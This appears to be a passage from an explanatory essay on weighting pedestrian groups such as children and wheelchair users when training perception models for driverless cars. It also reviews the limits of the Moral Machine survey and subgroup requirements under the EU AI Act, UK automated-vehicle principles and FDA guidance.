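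The visitors volunteered for the survey, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. The website also made them choose which group the car should spare. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) ran a version that let people ask the car to treat both groups equally, and most did. So the original survey may show whom people would spare if forced to choose, rather than how they want cars to decide.

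Even an accurate survey couldn't settle the ethics. Respondents also tended to spare people of high social status over those of low status. Anyone who cites the survey as a reason to favour children has to explain why it isn't also a reason to favour executives over homeless people, and that explanation will be a moral argument independent of the survey.

The survey has little bearing on training weights. Its scenarios gave everyone's age as certain, whereas real detectors can misjudge it. It also didn't measure how many false stops visitors would accept to detect one more child, which is the trade-off developers face.

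### Who writes the list of groups

Every rule so far needs a list of groups, and whoever writes the list partly determines the result. Brandão defines a child as a human between birth and puberty, while Caetano and colleagues include everyone under 18. A 15-year-old would therefore be an adult in one study and a child in the other. Brandão labelled everyone himself and sorted people into male and female by appearance. He acknowledges that this could do harm by reinforcing wrong ideas about gender, but he thinks the results are still a meaningful sign of unequal safety.

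Training weights are relative, so doubling all of them doesn't change the balance between groups. If a developer raises the weights for children and police officers but not for wheelchair users, wheelchair users lose influence on training, even though nobody chose to count them for less.

Listing every group is impossible. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as being a child, using a wheelchair or wearing reflective clothing, define 1,024 combinations. In the earlier example, testing 300 people without a miss gave an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. Testing 300 people in each combination would take more than 300,000 people, and some combinations, such as a child in a wheelchair at night, would be very hard to find.

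Developers can protect some groups they haven't named by training on the examples the model handles worst. For instance, they might minimise the average loss over the 5% of labelled people with the highest loss, instead of over everyone. A woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet could then have more influence on training without a category of her own. But like focal loss, this method also emphasises mislabelled boxes, and it can't help people the annotators didn't label.

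No such method can assign a severity weight, because it has no information about who the people are or what an error would do to them. A reasonable default is that no person counts for less than an ordinary adult. The developer can then raise the weight for groups where there is a good case for it, publish the list of groups with the reasons, and let people who are missing from it object.

### What the rules require now

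The current text of *Article 10* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the data used to train and test a "high-risk" system to be "sufficiently representative" for its purpose, including with regard to the groups of people on whom it will be used. Developers must look for biases likely to affect health and safety, try to correct them, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The Act also requires them to consider whether a system could harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, and to state its performance on specific groups where appropriate.

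"Representative" is an ambiguous standard for a rare group. If 1% of the pedestrians on a street are children, a training set in which 1% of the pedestrians are children represents the street accurately but may have too few children for a model to learn from. The duty to look for harmful biases is more useful because it depends on what could happen to people rather than on their share of the data.

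Developers don't have to meet these requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review notes that the later date covers medical devices. If a company puts a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A program that reads chest X-rays and goes on sale in July 2028 could be exempt for years. The European Commission can also relax individual duties where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection.

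Cars are almost entirely outside these rules. The Act puts vehicle law in a separate list, Section B, and applies only a few of its articles, not including Article 10, to products on that list. Under the European Commission's *Article 109*, officials must take the high-risk requirements into account when they write later rules on AI safety components in vehicles, which is much weaker than a duty on carmakers. In the 2026 negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving every regulated product to Section B. According to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations omnibus on AI* (2026), member states objected that this would largely exempt medical devices, toys and lifts from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future.

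The July regulation does make it easier to test for some gaps. It lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, when they can't detect or correct a bias without it. They must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. This could help them measure how well a model works for disabled people. Age isn't in the EU's special categories of data, so the ordinary privacy rules still apply to age labels. Carmakers also appear unable to use the new permission for their high-risk systems because of the limits on Section B.

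In June 2026 the UK government published draft safety principles for deciding whether a car may drive itself on public roads in Great Britain (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). One principle requires cars to interact safely with all road users, "particularly vulnerable road users" (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

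The draft principles build on a standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If regulators apply this standard only on average, a fleet could meet it because it rarely hits adults, and still be less safe outside a school than a careful human driver. Regulators could prevent this by asking for separate evidence on children.

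In the United States, the most detailed federal guidance on subgroups concerns medical devices, and it isn't legally binding. In 2017 the FDA recommended that manufacturers analyse and report the results of clinical studies by age, race and ethnicity. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA also asks for performance by subgroup, because a good overall result can hide poor performance for some patients.
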